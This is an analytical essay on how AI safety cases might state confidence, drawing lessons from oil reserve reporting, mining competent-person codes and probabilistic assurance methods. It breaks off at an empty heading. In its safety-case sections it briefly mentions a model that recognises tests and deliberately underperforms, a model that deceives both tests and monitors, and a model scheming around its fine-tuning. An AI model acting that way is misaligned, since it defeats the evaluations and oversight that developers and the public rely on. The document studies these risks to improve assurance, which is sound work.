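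Shell's proved reserves figures in Nigeria depended on forecasts that it could raise output enough to produce the oil before its licences expired. According to an internal presentation in January 2000, these forecasts appeared to have been "reverse engineered" to support the figures. In Oman, output was falling steeply by 2001, but Shell kept its reserves on the books using what it called an "aspirational" forecast. These are more like failures of honesty than of definition, and it is hard to imagine wording that would have prevented them.

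Shell's internal checks were also weak. Its worldwide reserves auditor was a retired engineer who worked part-time, had no staff and reported to the managers whose figures he audited. From January 1999 until September 2003 he rated no local unit "unsatisfactory". The guidelines told staff to "exert caution" about removing reserves that no longer qualified, so as to limit fluctuations, and managers looked for new reserves to offset any removals.

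Vague language seems to have made the delay easier. Internal notes described past estimates as "somewhat aggressive" and about a billion barrels as "potentially at risk", but did not recommend removing them. Lawyers for Sir Philip Watts, the former chairman, later argued in his defence that none of the warnings cited by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, had stated that the reserves were false or that Shell should remove them (Mondaq, *Letter from Sir Philip Watts to the FSA*). A note giving a 60% probability that the billion barrels would fail the SEC's test would have been harder to dismiss.

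The FSA, quoting company documents, reported that executives were under pressure to raise reserves and had inappropriate incentives to do so. This gives some support for a link between pay and the overstatement, but it does not show how much of the overstatement bonuses caused. The SEC did not include executive pay among the three causes it gave.

SEC's *Royal Dutch Petroleum Company and the "Shell" Transport and Trading Company, P.L.C* (2004) lists penalties of $120 million in the United States and £17 million in Britain, and a commitment to spend $5 million on a compliance programme. Shell settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested them. The chairman and the head of exploration and production resigned at the boards' request, but the FSA ended its enquiries into individuals without taking action, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority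 Closes Enquiries Into Shell Individuals* (2005). Oil & Gas Journal's *Regulatory rulings on Shell's reserves* reports that the US Department of Justice decided not to prosecute the company. In April 2010 the SEC began distributing $113.5 million to investors, according to NYU Law's *Royal Dutch Petroleum Company*.

### How often the outcome falls inside the range

Shell might have been an exception, so the broader question is whether 90% estimates across the industry come true about 90% of the time. For a long time outsiders could not check, because companies rarely publish their probabilistic forecasts. But Norway's petroleum regulator had been collecting them and gave researchers confidential access. *Production Forecasting* (Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues, 2020) compared the forecasts that companies made when they decided to develop a field with what the field then produced.

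They had usable ranges for 32 oil fields, and compared forecast and actual production over the first four years.

| Actual production | Expected if forecasts were well calibrated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Below the low estimate | 10% | 59% |
| Between the low and high estimates | 80% | 31% |
| Above the high estimate | 10% | 10% |

Production should have reached the low estimate in 90% of the fields, but did so in only 41%. About 30% of the fields produced less than half of their average forecast. The high estimates were about right. Production should have fallen between the low and high estimates in 80% of the fields, but did so in only 31%. Although 32 fields is a small sample, bad luck is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, and Bratvold and colleagues point out that luck should produce errors in both directions.

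Some of the gap may come from the analysis. To get a range for four years, Bratvold and colleagues added the variances of the separate years, which assumes that a disappointing first year has no bearing on the second. In a real field it probably does, so the four-year ranges should have been wider. This problem should get worse as more years are added, but the results were similar for totals covering two to seven years. It also does little to explain their finding that 27 of the 32 fields produced less than the central forecast. Another weakness is that Norway's early guidelines did not specify which probabilities the low and high estimates should have, so some companies may not have meant 90% and 10%.

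Projects started an average of 202 days late. The researchers adjusted for this by counting from the actual start of production, which made the forecasts look better than they would have otherwise.

These forecasts covered early production, whereas the proved reserves that companies report to investors cover everything a field will yield over its life. After 20 years, total production across the Norwegian fields did come close to the average forecast, although most of the fields that achieved this had needed extra investment beyond the original plan. The study therefore shows that engineers with a defined probability and a well-understood quantity could still be badly wrong about how sure they were, not that only 41% of proved reserves estimates turn out to be right.

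The forecasts also didn't improve. The average shortfall narrowed between 1996 and 2008, then widened, and by 2017 it was back to about half of the forecast. Over the same period, the yearly number of papers on probabilistic production forecasting grew by more than 600%. Bratvold and colleagues observe that the industry put much less effort into checking its forecasts than into making them more sophisticated.

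They suggest two explanations. Engineers may honestly focus on what is special about their own project and forget how often similar projects disappoint, or they may exaggerate so that managers will approve the project. To support the second explanation, they found that forecasts were more optimistic when oil prices were low, which is when a project needs higher production to look profitable. This evidence is weak because prices and optimism were almost unrelated in the same year. The relationship became substantial only with a lag of several years and a smoothed trend line, a combination that can easily produce a correlation by accident.

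Later work used data from 71 Norwegian oil fields. *Field features do not explain greenfield production forecasting bias* tested whether measurable features such as a field's size or complexity could predict which forecasts would be too optimistic, and found that they could not. Nesvold and Bratvold (2022), in *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts*, examined whether companies could use past errors to correct new forecasts. Such a correction is possible only because the forecasts included probabilities.

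### Which AI safety claims could work the same way

The petroleum definition is workable because everyone measures barrels the same way and estimates can eventually be checked against production. Companies must also withdraw reserves that no longer qualify, and a regulator can punish them if they don't. The Norwegian forecasts were of a measurable quantity and could be checked against later production, and a regulator collected them, but for two decades nobody systematically compared them with the results. Shell had a regulator and a duty to revise its figures, but still avoided revising them for years. An AI standard would need all of these conditions, and somebody would have to compare the confidence claims with the outcomes.

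AI safety claims vary a great deal in how far they meet even the first two conditions:

| Claim | Can anyone measure it? | When would events test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can take the model offline within seven days | Yes, in days | At the next realistic drill or real shutdown |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts at misuse succeed | Yes, if the developer can detect the successes | Within months of release |
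| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Only indirectly, through test tasks | When someone draws the ability out of it, which may never happen |
| Unknown, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" | There is no agreed measure | Perhaps never |
| The yearly risk of an event with 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million | The deaths, but not the probability | Not within any useful period |

The claims at the top of the table could support something quite like a P90. A developer might report that it is 90% sure it can shut the model down within five days, then publish the times from its drills. After enough drills, a reviewer could check whether about nine in ten took five days or less. If one drill took a month, the developer would have to revise the figure, as an oil company must when a well comes up dry.

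People most want a safety case report to settle the claims at the bottom, but the petroleum model is much less useful for those. Everyone would expect a year without a catastrophe whether the true risk was one in ten million or one in a thousand. A developer could write "90%" beside such a claim, but there would be no equivalent of later production figures to check it against.

Some of the petroleum rules about evidence might transfer to AI safety cases even where the 90% threshold doesn't. An engineer can support a proved estimate with results from a similar reservoir, but Rule 4-10 requires that reservoir's properties, taken together, to be no more favourable than those of the reservoir being estimated. An equivalent rule would let an AI developer rely on a test of dangerous abilities only if the testers had at least as much skill, time and computing power as a realistic attacker. Reviewers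 could check that without agreeing on any probability. For projects that might not go ahead, SEC staff guidance in 2001 suggested evidence of commitment, such as signed sales contracts and approved budgets. Applying that test would have required Shell to remove the Gorgon field from its proved reserves, however confident its managers were.

Enforcement also differs. The SEC could compare Shell's figures with a legal definition and penalise the company for misleading investors, whereas withdrawing an overstated AI safety claim is largely up to the developer that made it. Under the SEC's condition about later data, a cautious rating should usually prove too pessimistic, but Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 went in the less reassuring direction. One revision is too few to judge by, but a long run in the same direction would be evidence about whether the original ratings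 were cautious, even if "low" was never given a number.

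## How mineral reporting grades confidence without a number

Like oil companies, mining companies own assets that nobody can see, and their investors rely on the company's own experts. The mining industry's reporting codes sort estimates into classes and describe in words how much confidence each class requires, with no equivalent of the oil industry's P90. They also make a named professional answerable for the choice of class.

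The best-known code was first published in 1989 by JORC, the Australasian Joint Ore Reserves Committee. The stock exchanges of Australia and New Zealand made it compulsory for listed companies. Codes in other countries follow a shared model from CRIRSCO, the international committee for mineral reporting standards. CRIRSCO's *International Reporting Template* (2024) contains sixteen standard definitions, and each member's national code must use these definitions or ones that don't differ materially.

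Earlier vocabulary was much looser. *Evolution of Mineral Resource Classification from 1980 to 2014* (Parker and Dohm, 2014) describes a 1980 US government system that already had "measured", "indicated" and "inferred" resources, but allowed a company to infer a resource without taking any samples. People also added labels such as "marginal", "speculative" and "hypothetical". In Canada in the 1990s there were "geological" resources, which Parker and Dohm describe as everything down to the centre of the earth. The 1989 code allowed only the original three words for resources.

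### Five classes and how an estimate moves between them

A mineral "resource" is material in the ground with reasonable prospects of economic extraction. A "reserve" is the part of a resource that a company could mine profitably, according to a detailed study.

| Class | What the evidence has to support | What it can become |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred resource | An inference, from limited sampling, that the mineral continues between the sample points | An indicated resource, after more exploration |
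| Indicated resource | Planning a mine and evaluating whether it would pay | A probable reserve |
| Measured resource | Detailed planning and a final evaluation of whether the mine would pay | A proved or probable reserve |
| Probable reserve | A decision to develop the deposit | A proved reserve, if the geology is already "measured" |
| Proved reserve | The same decision, with the highest confidence | No higher class |

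The three resource classes mostly reflect how closely the company has sampled the rock. Parker and Dohm illustrate this with zinc at the Antamina mine. Drill holes 75 or 50 metres apart missed much of the high-grade zinc. Holes 25 metres apart gave a fairly good picture, judged against the blast holes miners drilled every 7 metres.

Whether a resource can be reported as a reserve depends on what the codes call "modifying factors", which include mining methods, processing, infrastructure, prices, legal rights, permits and effects on local people. Suppose a company has drilled a deposit closely enough to call it measured, but doesn't know whether it will get an environmental permit. It might report a probable reserve, then a proved one once it has the permit. If the resource were only indicated, the reserve would stay probable even with every permit and sales contract in place because, as CRIRSCO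 explains, confidence in the modifying factors can never make up for weaker geology.

This rule could be useful in safety cases because it stops a developer from using strong evidence for one claim to hide weak evidence for another. But it only sets an upper limit on confidence, and a conclusion that depends on several uncertain steps can be much less likely than the weakest step.

The classes also combine two kinds of doubt that petroleum reporting keeps apart. A reserve might be classed as "probable" because confidence in the geology is only moderate or because a modifying factor, such as a permit, is uncertain. An investor can't tell which from the word alone. The company has to explain the effect of the modifying factors separately.

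None of the classes has a percentage, but the template explains "reasonable prospects" of extraction as "more likely than not", which implies a probability above 50%. It also states an expectation that more exploration could upgrade the majority of inferred resources. Outsiders can check this forecast over time. It has changed since 1997, when the industry's definitions warned readers not to assume that any of an inferred resource would be upgraded. Parker and Dohm observe that many practitioners and executives still think of the definitions they learned when they entered the industry.

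The rules also bar companies from adding resources to reserves or reporting tonnages under labels of their own. An estimate of 10,863,000 tonnes at 8.23% should appear as 11 million tonnes at 8.2%, because the extra digits imply precision that the estimate doesn't have. A company that revises its figures should explain significant changes from the previous statement. A similar explanation would have helped readers when Anthropic changed "very low" to "low".

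### The competent person

The template calls the choice of class "a matter for skilled judgement" and gives it to a competent person. In a 2025 presentation, Kirkham (2025) described the system as self-regulation based on principles, which does not prescribe how to make an estimate. The safeguards therefore apply mostly to the person:

- A competent person needs at least five years of relevant experience, and must belong to a professional organisation that can suspend or expel its members.
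- The company must publish the person's name, employer and relationship with the company, and any potential conflict of interest.
- The person must document the assumptions behind the estimate and comment on anything that an investor would reasonably expect to know.
- The company needs the person's written consent to the form and context in which the estimate appears.

Competent persons can be employees of the company, and its board remains responsible for the public report. Shell's reserves auditor reported to the managers whose figures he audited. These rules alone would not have prevented that, but they would have required his name and his relationship with Shell to appear beside any estimate he signed.

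"Relevant" experience is partly a matter of common sense. CRIRSCO suggests that someone with 20 years' experience of various hard-rock deposits may not need five more years on a particular type of copper deposit, but experience of large base-metal deposits may not qualify someone to estimate gold in narrow veins. The test is whether the person could face their peers and demonstrate competence, and anyone in doubt should ask experienced colleagues or decline the job.

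The Australasian committee has been trying to strengthen this part of its code. Mallesons' *Your guide to the 2024 draft JORC Code* (2024) lists wider eligibility rules for competent persons, a new "Specialist" role, and more requirements to reconcile estimates with later results. Allens' *Latest updates to the next version of the JORC Code* (2025) reports more than 8,200 comments on the draft, mostly from technical professionals. The committee sent a revised draft to the stock exchange and the regulator in June 2025. According to JORC (2026), it was still finalising a "provisional JORC Code 2026" in March 2026, with a consultation on listing rules and a transition period to follow, so the 2012 edition remained in force. The international template dates from June 2024, and UNECE's *Guidance Note on the use of the CRIRSCO-UNFC Bridging Document* (2026), published in April, still uses that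 version.

### Canada after Bre-X

Bre-X, a small Canadian company, claimed to have found an enormous gold deposit at Busang in Indonesia. The claim collapsed in 1997, when independent tests showed that somebody had been adding gold to the samples. Canada's securities regulators responded with a rule called National Instrument 43-101.

The rule covers written and spoken statements about the science and engineering of a mineral project, including those in news releases. Companies must base such statements on a technical report, or other information, that a "qualified person" (Canada's term for a competent person) prepared or supervised. The British Columbia Securities Commission (BCSC) described these requirements in *Standards Of Disclosure For Mineral Projects*, guidance it has since replaced.

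A required confidence level would have offered little protection against the Bre-X fraud. Statistical methods estimate how much samples vary, and careful tampering can make them agree very well. A qualified person can be fooled too, but has a duty to look for problems with the data and could lose their career for ignoring them. AI developers face a similar problem if a model can recognise a test and deliberately do badly. The results might then be consistent over thousands of trials and still be very weak evidence of what the model can do.

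By 2005, Canada's rule included an exception that let companies publish early economic studies with inferred resources in them if a warning appeared next to the results. The Canadian mining institute had said in its standards to leave inferred resources out of economic studies. Parker and Dohm say that the exception led companies to issue such studies widely, at a time when that guidance was not generally known.

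### What "sufficient confidence" means in practice

Many practitioners do use a number when they choose a class, even though the codes don't require one. Parker and Dohm recommend the following rule:

- Indicated: the company is 90% confident that a year's production will be within 15% of the estimate.
- Measured: the company is 90% confident that a quarter's or a month's production will be within 15% of the estimate.
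- Inferred: there is too little geological information to establish a confidence level.

The 15% comes from the economics of mining, since a mine that produces less than 85% of its estimate will often make a loss that year. Under the rule for indicated resources, a shortfall that large should happen in about one year in 20, which Parker and Dohm consider a normal business risk. Quarterly accuracy matters for measured resources because managers can usually change the mine plan in time to prevent a loss.

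To apply the rule, an engineer calculates the standard error of the estimate, which is the typical size of its error. If errors follow a normal distribution, the 90% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, so staying within 15% requires a standard error of at most about 9% of the estimate. If the four quarters of a year have independent errors, some of them cancel out, and the percentage error shrinks with the square root of the number of periods. The percentage error for the year is then half that for a quarter. Being within 15% over a quarter therefore means being within 7.5% over a year, which makes "measured" twice as demanding as "indicated".

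Parker and Dohm apply these limits to a 2010 plan for Oyu Tolgoi, a copper mine in Mongolia:

| Distance between drill holes | Year 1: 90% interval | Year 1: class | Year 5: 90% interval | Year 5: class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m | ±11.0% | Indicated | ±2.8% | Measured |
| 50 m | ±18.3% | Inferred | ±6.7% | Measured |
| 70 m | ±25.7% | Inferred | ±8.8% | Indicated |
| 100 m | ±52.4% | Inferred | ±14.7% | Indicated |

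With holes 50 metres apart, the ore for the fifth year is classed as measured, but the ore for the first year is classed only as inferred. This is mainly because the plan for the first year covers about a tenth as much rock, so fewer errors cancel out. The class therefore depends on the mining schedule as well as the geology.

The interval also depends on whether it covers a quarter or a month. For the fifth year, with holes 50 metres apart, it is about ±13% over a quarter but ±23% over a month, if the errors are independent. Two competent persons could follow the same rule, choose different periods, and disagree about whether this ore is measured. So even a rule with a 90% threshold needs a fixed time period to give comparable results.

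What the engineer includes in the calculation can matter even more. For the first year, with the drilling that existed in 2010, the calculation gave ±28.7% when it left out dykes and ±56.1% when it included them. Dykes are sheets of rock that cut through the ore and may contain no metal.

The rule also doesn't protect investors against a persistent error, even one well within the 15% limit. In another of Parker and Dohm's examples, a copper mine whose ore is 10% poorer than expected throughout its life loses 60% of its net present value (the value today of its future cash flows).

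Some companies use scorecards to make these judgements more consistent. At the mining company Anglo American, geologists give each factor, such as the quality of the samples, a weight of 1, 3 or 5 and a confidence rating from 0 to 5. They multiply the two and add up the results. An indicated resource should get at least half of the possible total. A high rating on one factor can therefore make up for a low rating on another, whereas confidence in a reserve is limited by confidence in its geology. Suppose three factors have weights of 5, 3 and 1, and ratings of 4, 1 and 2. The total is 25 out of 45, which is enough for "indicated" despite the rating of 1 on the second factor. Parker and Dohm think scorecards are too complicated for public resource statements but make peer review easier.

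### The SEC's attempt to require numbers

The SEC's *Modernization of Property Disclosures for Mining Registrants* (2016) proposed making quantified uncertainty compulsory. For every indicated or measured resource, a qualified person would have had to state the accuracy of the production estimates at a given confidence level. For example, a company might report an accuracy of ±10% at 90% confidence for annual production, meaning a nine in ten chance that actual production will be between 90% and 110% of the plan. For inferred resources, the qualified person would have had to state the minimum percentage they expected to be upgraded with further exploration.

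The SEC did not propose a minimum accuracy, because deposits vary naturally. A company could still have called a poor estimate "indicated", but readers would have seen how poor it was.

About twenty companies, professional bodies and individuals opposed the requirement for indicated and measured resources, including the mining companies BHP and Rio Tinto and the Australasian committee itself. The Federal Register (2018), which printed the final rule, summarises their objections. Commenters said that a numerical assessment might be unnecessary for some deposits, or that the company might not have one. One argued that the cost would outweigh the benefit for most companies. Another preferred ratings such as "low", "medium" and "high", arguing that numbers fail to account for uncertainty in the underlying geology. Several commenters said that nobody could realistically estimate the percentage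 for inferred resources.

The cost objection is reasonable, particularly for small companies. The argument for "low", "medium" and "high" is weaker, because whoever chooses one of those words faces the same uncertain geology. Experiments with climate reports also suggest that readers would interpret the words differently. The SEC had proposed that qualified persons account for errors that the statistics leave out. For example, an engineer who calculates ±15% at 90% confidence but has doubts about the laboratory might widen the range to ±25%, or keep ±15% and claim only 80% confidence.

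The SEC dropped the requirement in 2018. It still called the method consistent with best practice, but accepted that requiring it everywhere could be impractical, burdensome and expensive. Under the final rule, the qualified person must justify the class, list every factor considered in judging the uncertainty, and explain how each affected the conclusion. Anyone who chooses to give a number must adjust it for sources of error that the calculation leaves out.

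Some words in the final rule are also confusing. It defines a measured resource by "conclusive" evidence, which several commenters called unrealistic. The SEC kept the word but explained that it did not mean there was no uncertainty. An indicated resource requires "reasonable certainty" that the mineral continues between sample points. The SEC's petroleum rule uses the same phrase and sets it at a 90% probability for probabilistic estimates, but the mining definition has no percentage.

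### Accountability compared with a threshold

The mining system is good at making experts give reasons for their classifications, but it does not do well at making them use the same words in the same way. Investors can see who chose "measured" and on what basis, but two competent persons may have required different degrees of accuracy. In the title of a 2011 work cited by the SEC, P. R. Stephenson warned that a project's viability "may hang on" one qualified person's judgment. The best test of consistency would be to give several experts the same drilling data and compare the classes they choose. Before deciding whether ratings of AI safety cases need numbers, a standards body could cheaply run the same test by giving one safety case to several reviewers.

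A threshold makes the intended meaning clearer, but it doesn't make the figures right, as the Norwegian oil forecasts showed. Accountability is easier than a threshold to apply to claims that events may never test. A disciplinary panel doesn't have to wait for a disaster to ask whether an expert disclosed an important assumption or ignored contrary evidence. It could ask the same about a claim that unknown misalignment is "very unlikely".

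But a panel needs a shared idea of good practice to judge against. "Sufficient to support mine planning" is meaningful because mining engineers know roughly how accurate a plan has to be, and can work back from the losses a bad estimate would cause. If an AI developer defined its highest grade of confidence as "sufficient to support public release", the definition would be circular, because developers and their critics disagree about how much evidence a release requires. The developer would first have to say what probability of error it could accept, and how much harm an error could do.

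A developer could combine the two approaches by publishing a probability range for each main claim and having a named person sign it and explain the evidence. The signed explanation would still be useful for claims that nobody can quantify honestly.

### Who could sign for an AI model

Few people, if any, could have five years' experience of safety cases for frontier AI, because developers began adopting them only in 2024. An AI standard would have to accept experience from related work, as the mining template does. A nuclear safety engineer would know how to build and challenge an argument, but might not know how a model could conceal an ability. Someone who tests models might understand concealment but not know how to build or challenge a safety argument.

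The mining rules allow experts to divide the work, with each one named and responsible for a part. In an AI safety case, one person could sign for the tests of a model's abilities, another for its safeguards and a third for the overall argument. Under the mining rules, competent persons who rely on an expert without that status should disclose who the expert is, why they relied on that expert and how they checked the information. The same disclosure would suit AI reports, where the person signing the conclusion is unlikely to have run all the tests.

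Some candidates already work for the developers. At OpenAI, the head of safety and the chief scientist can both veto a training run, so the company could name one of them as responsible for the stated level of confidence. An employee who owns shares in the company would have to disclose that conflict of interest. Outside reviewers such as METR could also sign, if they were independent enough and had seen the evidence. The consent rule would let them control how a developer quoted their verdict, so a company could not publish "METR agrees that the risk is low" unless METR approved the context.

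Professional discipline would be harder to reproduce in AI safety. Expulsion from a professional body is a serious threat to a geologist because listed companies need a member's signature on their estimates. An AI researcher expelled from a professional society could probably carry on working, unless regulators or customers refused unsigned safety case reports.

Nobody may be willing to sign some claims. Under the mining guidance, people should decline when they doubt their own competence, and a careful expert might well decline to sign a claim that the yearly risk of a mass-casualty event is below one in ten million. If the report left the signature blank, readers would at least learn that the developer had found nobody willing to take responsibility for the figure.

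## Whether the evidence about AI systems can support a number

Anyone who signs a claim at "95% confidence" needs a way to derive that figure from the evidence. Assurance 2.0 is a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed for building and assessing safety cases. Barrett and colleagues tried it on the claim from the cyber example that a developer could detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. They invented the input probabilities, so their results show how the method behaves but don't measure the safety of any real model.

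### Seven components and one figure

The claim allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to take the model offline. Each step has its own evidence and a "side-claim", a condition that must hold for the evidence to count, such as the emergency test being realistic. These make six components, and the seventh is the assumption that there is no delay between steps.

| Step | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | The two multiplied |
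|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the attack | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revising the safety case | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Taking the model offline | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| No delay between steps | None | 80% | 80% |

Barrett and colleagues combined the seven figures in two ways:

- The product method multiplies them all, which gives about 17%.
- The sum of doubts method adds up the doubts, where a doubt is 100% minus the confidence. Here they come to 150%. Subtracting that from 100% gives a negative number, which counts as zero.

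They then worked backwards from a target of 95% for the whole claim, assuming that all seven components have the same confidence p:

- Product: p^7 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927.
- Sum of doubts: 1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929.

Either way, each of the seven components needs a probability of about 99.3% for the conclusion to reach 95%. If the components were independent and each had a probability of 95%, the conclusion would reach only 0.95^7, or about 70%. This fragment is a small part of a full safety case. In a case with 70 such components, each would need about 99.93% to reach the same 95%.

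Barrett and colleagues expect developers to find such levels very hard to reach, particularly where a component is a forecast, such as the probability that executives would shut down a profitable model when the protocol required it. In a mock-up of a one-page summary for executives, they set the quantified confidence to "low", and they think an honest assessment of a realistic cyber case might well give the same result today.

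Multiplying the confidence in each component also penalises thoroughness. A developer that makes one overall judgement might put the seven-day claim at 90%. Another that splits the claim into seven components and is 97% sure of each gets 81%, even though it has probably done the better job. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise a figure by hand to allow for this, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

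### Correlated components and separate arguments

The components of a safety case are rarely independent. The same budget, staff and research may support both monitoring and the shutdown procedure, so if one is weak the other probably is too. When a conclusion requires every component to hold, this kind of correlation makes it more likely to be true. If there are seven components, each 95% likely to hold, the conclusion has a probability of 65% if no two can fail together, 70% if they are independent, and 95% if either all of them fail or none do.

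The 65% comes from the sum of doubts method, which gives a lower limit that holds for any correlation, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that this method assumes independence. Bloomfield and Rushby also show that the product method suits the seven-day claim better than it first appears to, because each step's estimate is already conditional on the success of the step before, and multiplying conditional probabilities is exact.

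For most other arguments, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method, because both give very low figures and mostly ignore how the argument works. Their newer approach chooses a formula according to how the sub-claims support the conclusion. They apply the formulas to three sub-claims at 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the sub-claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
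| All must hold, with any correlation | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| All must hold, and each is more likely once the earlier ones do | Product of conditional probabilities (90%, 89%, 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | Average | 85% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but their doubts overlap completely | Highest of the three | 90% |
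| Each supports the whole conclusion, and their doubts are independent | 100% minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The formula for combining the sub-claims affects the result here far more than a change of a few percentage points in any one estimate. Two developers with the same evidence and the same three estimates could honestly publish 61% and 99.7% if they disagreed about how the sub-claims combine. Readers could not detect this disagreement from a shared scale unless the developers also had to publish the structure of their arguments.

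The last row shows why separate arguments for the same claim are valuable. In another example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis gives 90%. If the doubts of 5% and 10% are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

But the assessor may be only 90% sure that the two arguments are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 99.5% by this figure and get just under 90%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. That seems too harsh, because the testing still counts even if the analysis adds nothing. Weighting 99.5% by 0.9 and 95% by 0.1 gives about 99%.

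For an AI model, the two arguments might be that tests found no dangerous ability and that monitors would catch any misuse. If confidence in each is 90% and they are independent, the combined confidence is 99%. If there is a 5% chance that the model can deceive both the tests and the monitors, and this accounts for half of the doubt about each argument, the combined confidence falls to about 94.7%. The remaining doubt is more than five times as large as it would be if the arguments were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

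### Sound argument first, probability second

Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to give an argument a probability only after it has passed every other check. An assessor first checks that the evidence is strong enough to accept and that each claim follows logically from the ones below it. Critics then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and the developer has to refute each one, change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. Small doubts also need to be counted, because ten minor warnings from an automated code checker might be acceptable where a hundred would not be.

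By then the assessor has accepted the conclusion, so Bloomfield and Rushby use the number only to compare arguments, find weak places, and decide how much further work a given level of risk justifies. A purely logical check treats each claim as true or not, so it can't show that one accepted claim is less certain than the rest.

They illustrate this with a model of software testing, whose inputs they admit were "plucked from the air". In the model, software that passes its tests has a 99.5% probability of being correct, but the probability was already about 98.5% before any testing, and an incorrect program would still pass 33% of the time. The weakness is in the test oracle, which decides whether each result is right. If the developer first checks that the specification is precise enough to test against, an incorrect program passes only 13% of the time. The probability that software is correct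 after passing rises by less than half a percentage point, to 99.85%, so anyone who looked only at that figure would miss most of the improvement.

Barrett and colleagues use probabilities in the same way to decide which doubt to investigate first. One defeater in the seven-day argument is that past attacks have gone undetected for weeks. Another is that staff under pressure might not follow the shutdown protocol. Under the product method, refuting the first would raise confidence in the claim from 17% to 25%, and refuting the second would raise it to 20%. They also judged the first easier to investigate and more likely to be upheld, so they ranked it higher. The ranking could still be right if all the probabilities were somewhat wrong, but the 17% would be much less reliable.

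Both words and numbers can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people read the phrase "fair chance" differently, and the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical estimates that left out much of the uncertainty while engineers worried about the seals in cold weather. A number derived from a poor argument can be worse than a vague word, which is the main reason to check the argument first.

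### Methods that give implausible answers

Two NASA researchers, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, examined twelve proposed methods for quantifying confidence in safety arguments. They changed the inputs in the inventors' own examples and, for every method, found cases where the answers no longer made sense. The inventors usually supported their methods with worked examples, not with controlled experiments or historical data. Graydon and Holloway concluded, as Barrett and colleagues quote them, that such methods "require further validation" before anyone bases a decision about a critical system on them.

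One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, which Bloomfield and Rushby recount, is an argument that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. The argument includes a side-claim that this list of hazards is complete. With 85% confidence that the list was complete, the method under review gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut the first figure to 0.01%, meaning that the list was almost certainly missing a hazard, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%.

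Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their approach avoids this. They would reject an argument with such a weak side-claim before doing any arithmetic, and if somebody insisted on the calculation, it would give 0.009%. This answers the example well because they multiply by the side-claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby's answer to another counterexample is less convincing. When an argument has twenty sub-claims and nineteen are strong, many methods produce a high figure even if the twentieth is very weak. They accept that their own formulas are not very sensitive to one sub-claim among many, but say that the logical check would catch a claim nobody believes. The check might still miss a claim that people half believe. If nineteen sub-claims are at 99% and a reviewer lets through a twentieth at 60%, the average is 97%. That average is reasonable if each sub-claim covers a different hazard and only one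 of the hazards will ever arise. If the system has to survive all twenty, the conclusion can't be more probable than 60%.

Many practitioners share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reduce a complicated body of evidence to one number. These are opinions from a small group, but developers would need people like them to produce and review the figures.

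### Asking a panel for the component figures

None of these formulas includes a way to get the first estimates. A common way is the Delphi method, in which experts each give an estimate, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own until they roughly agree. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2024. They gave the copies 40 different roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist, and ran up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average weighted towards the copies whose answers varied least between rounds.

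The panel answered 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions were posted after 1 December 2023 and the model's training data ended that October, so it could not have memorised the answers. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, even though the forecasters sometimes had more than six months of extra news. The panel also tended to be wrong more often when the copies disagreed more, although this result fell just short of statistical significance.

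This result is encouraging, but good calibration alone is a weak test. If 35 of the 100 events happened, somebody who answered "35%" to every question would be perfectly calibrated, but their answers wouldn't show which events were more likely. The panel avoided extreme probabilities, which probably helped its score. But safety cases often require distinguishing between extreme probabilities, such as whether a component is at 95% or 99.3%.

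Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the original cyber template. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme and get around its fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the answers typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. That makes the method reproducible, but copies of one model learned from the same data and can all be wrong in the same way. Some of the defeaters are also too vague to have a probability. For example, the panel gave 71% to the claim that cyber risks "may outpace monitoring", but no future event would settle whether that was a good estimate.

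Human panels have problems too. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a survey of how its staff used its models as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the overly coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

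A small survey can't rule out much, even if everyone agrees. If all of 15 randomly chosen employees say that a model can't replace a researcher, the 95% confidence limit still allows for up to 18% of all staff thinking that it can. This limit applies to what employees believe, which may differ from what the model can do. METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

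### Failures too rare to test for

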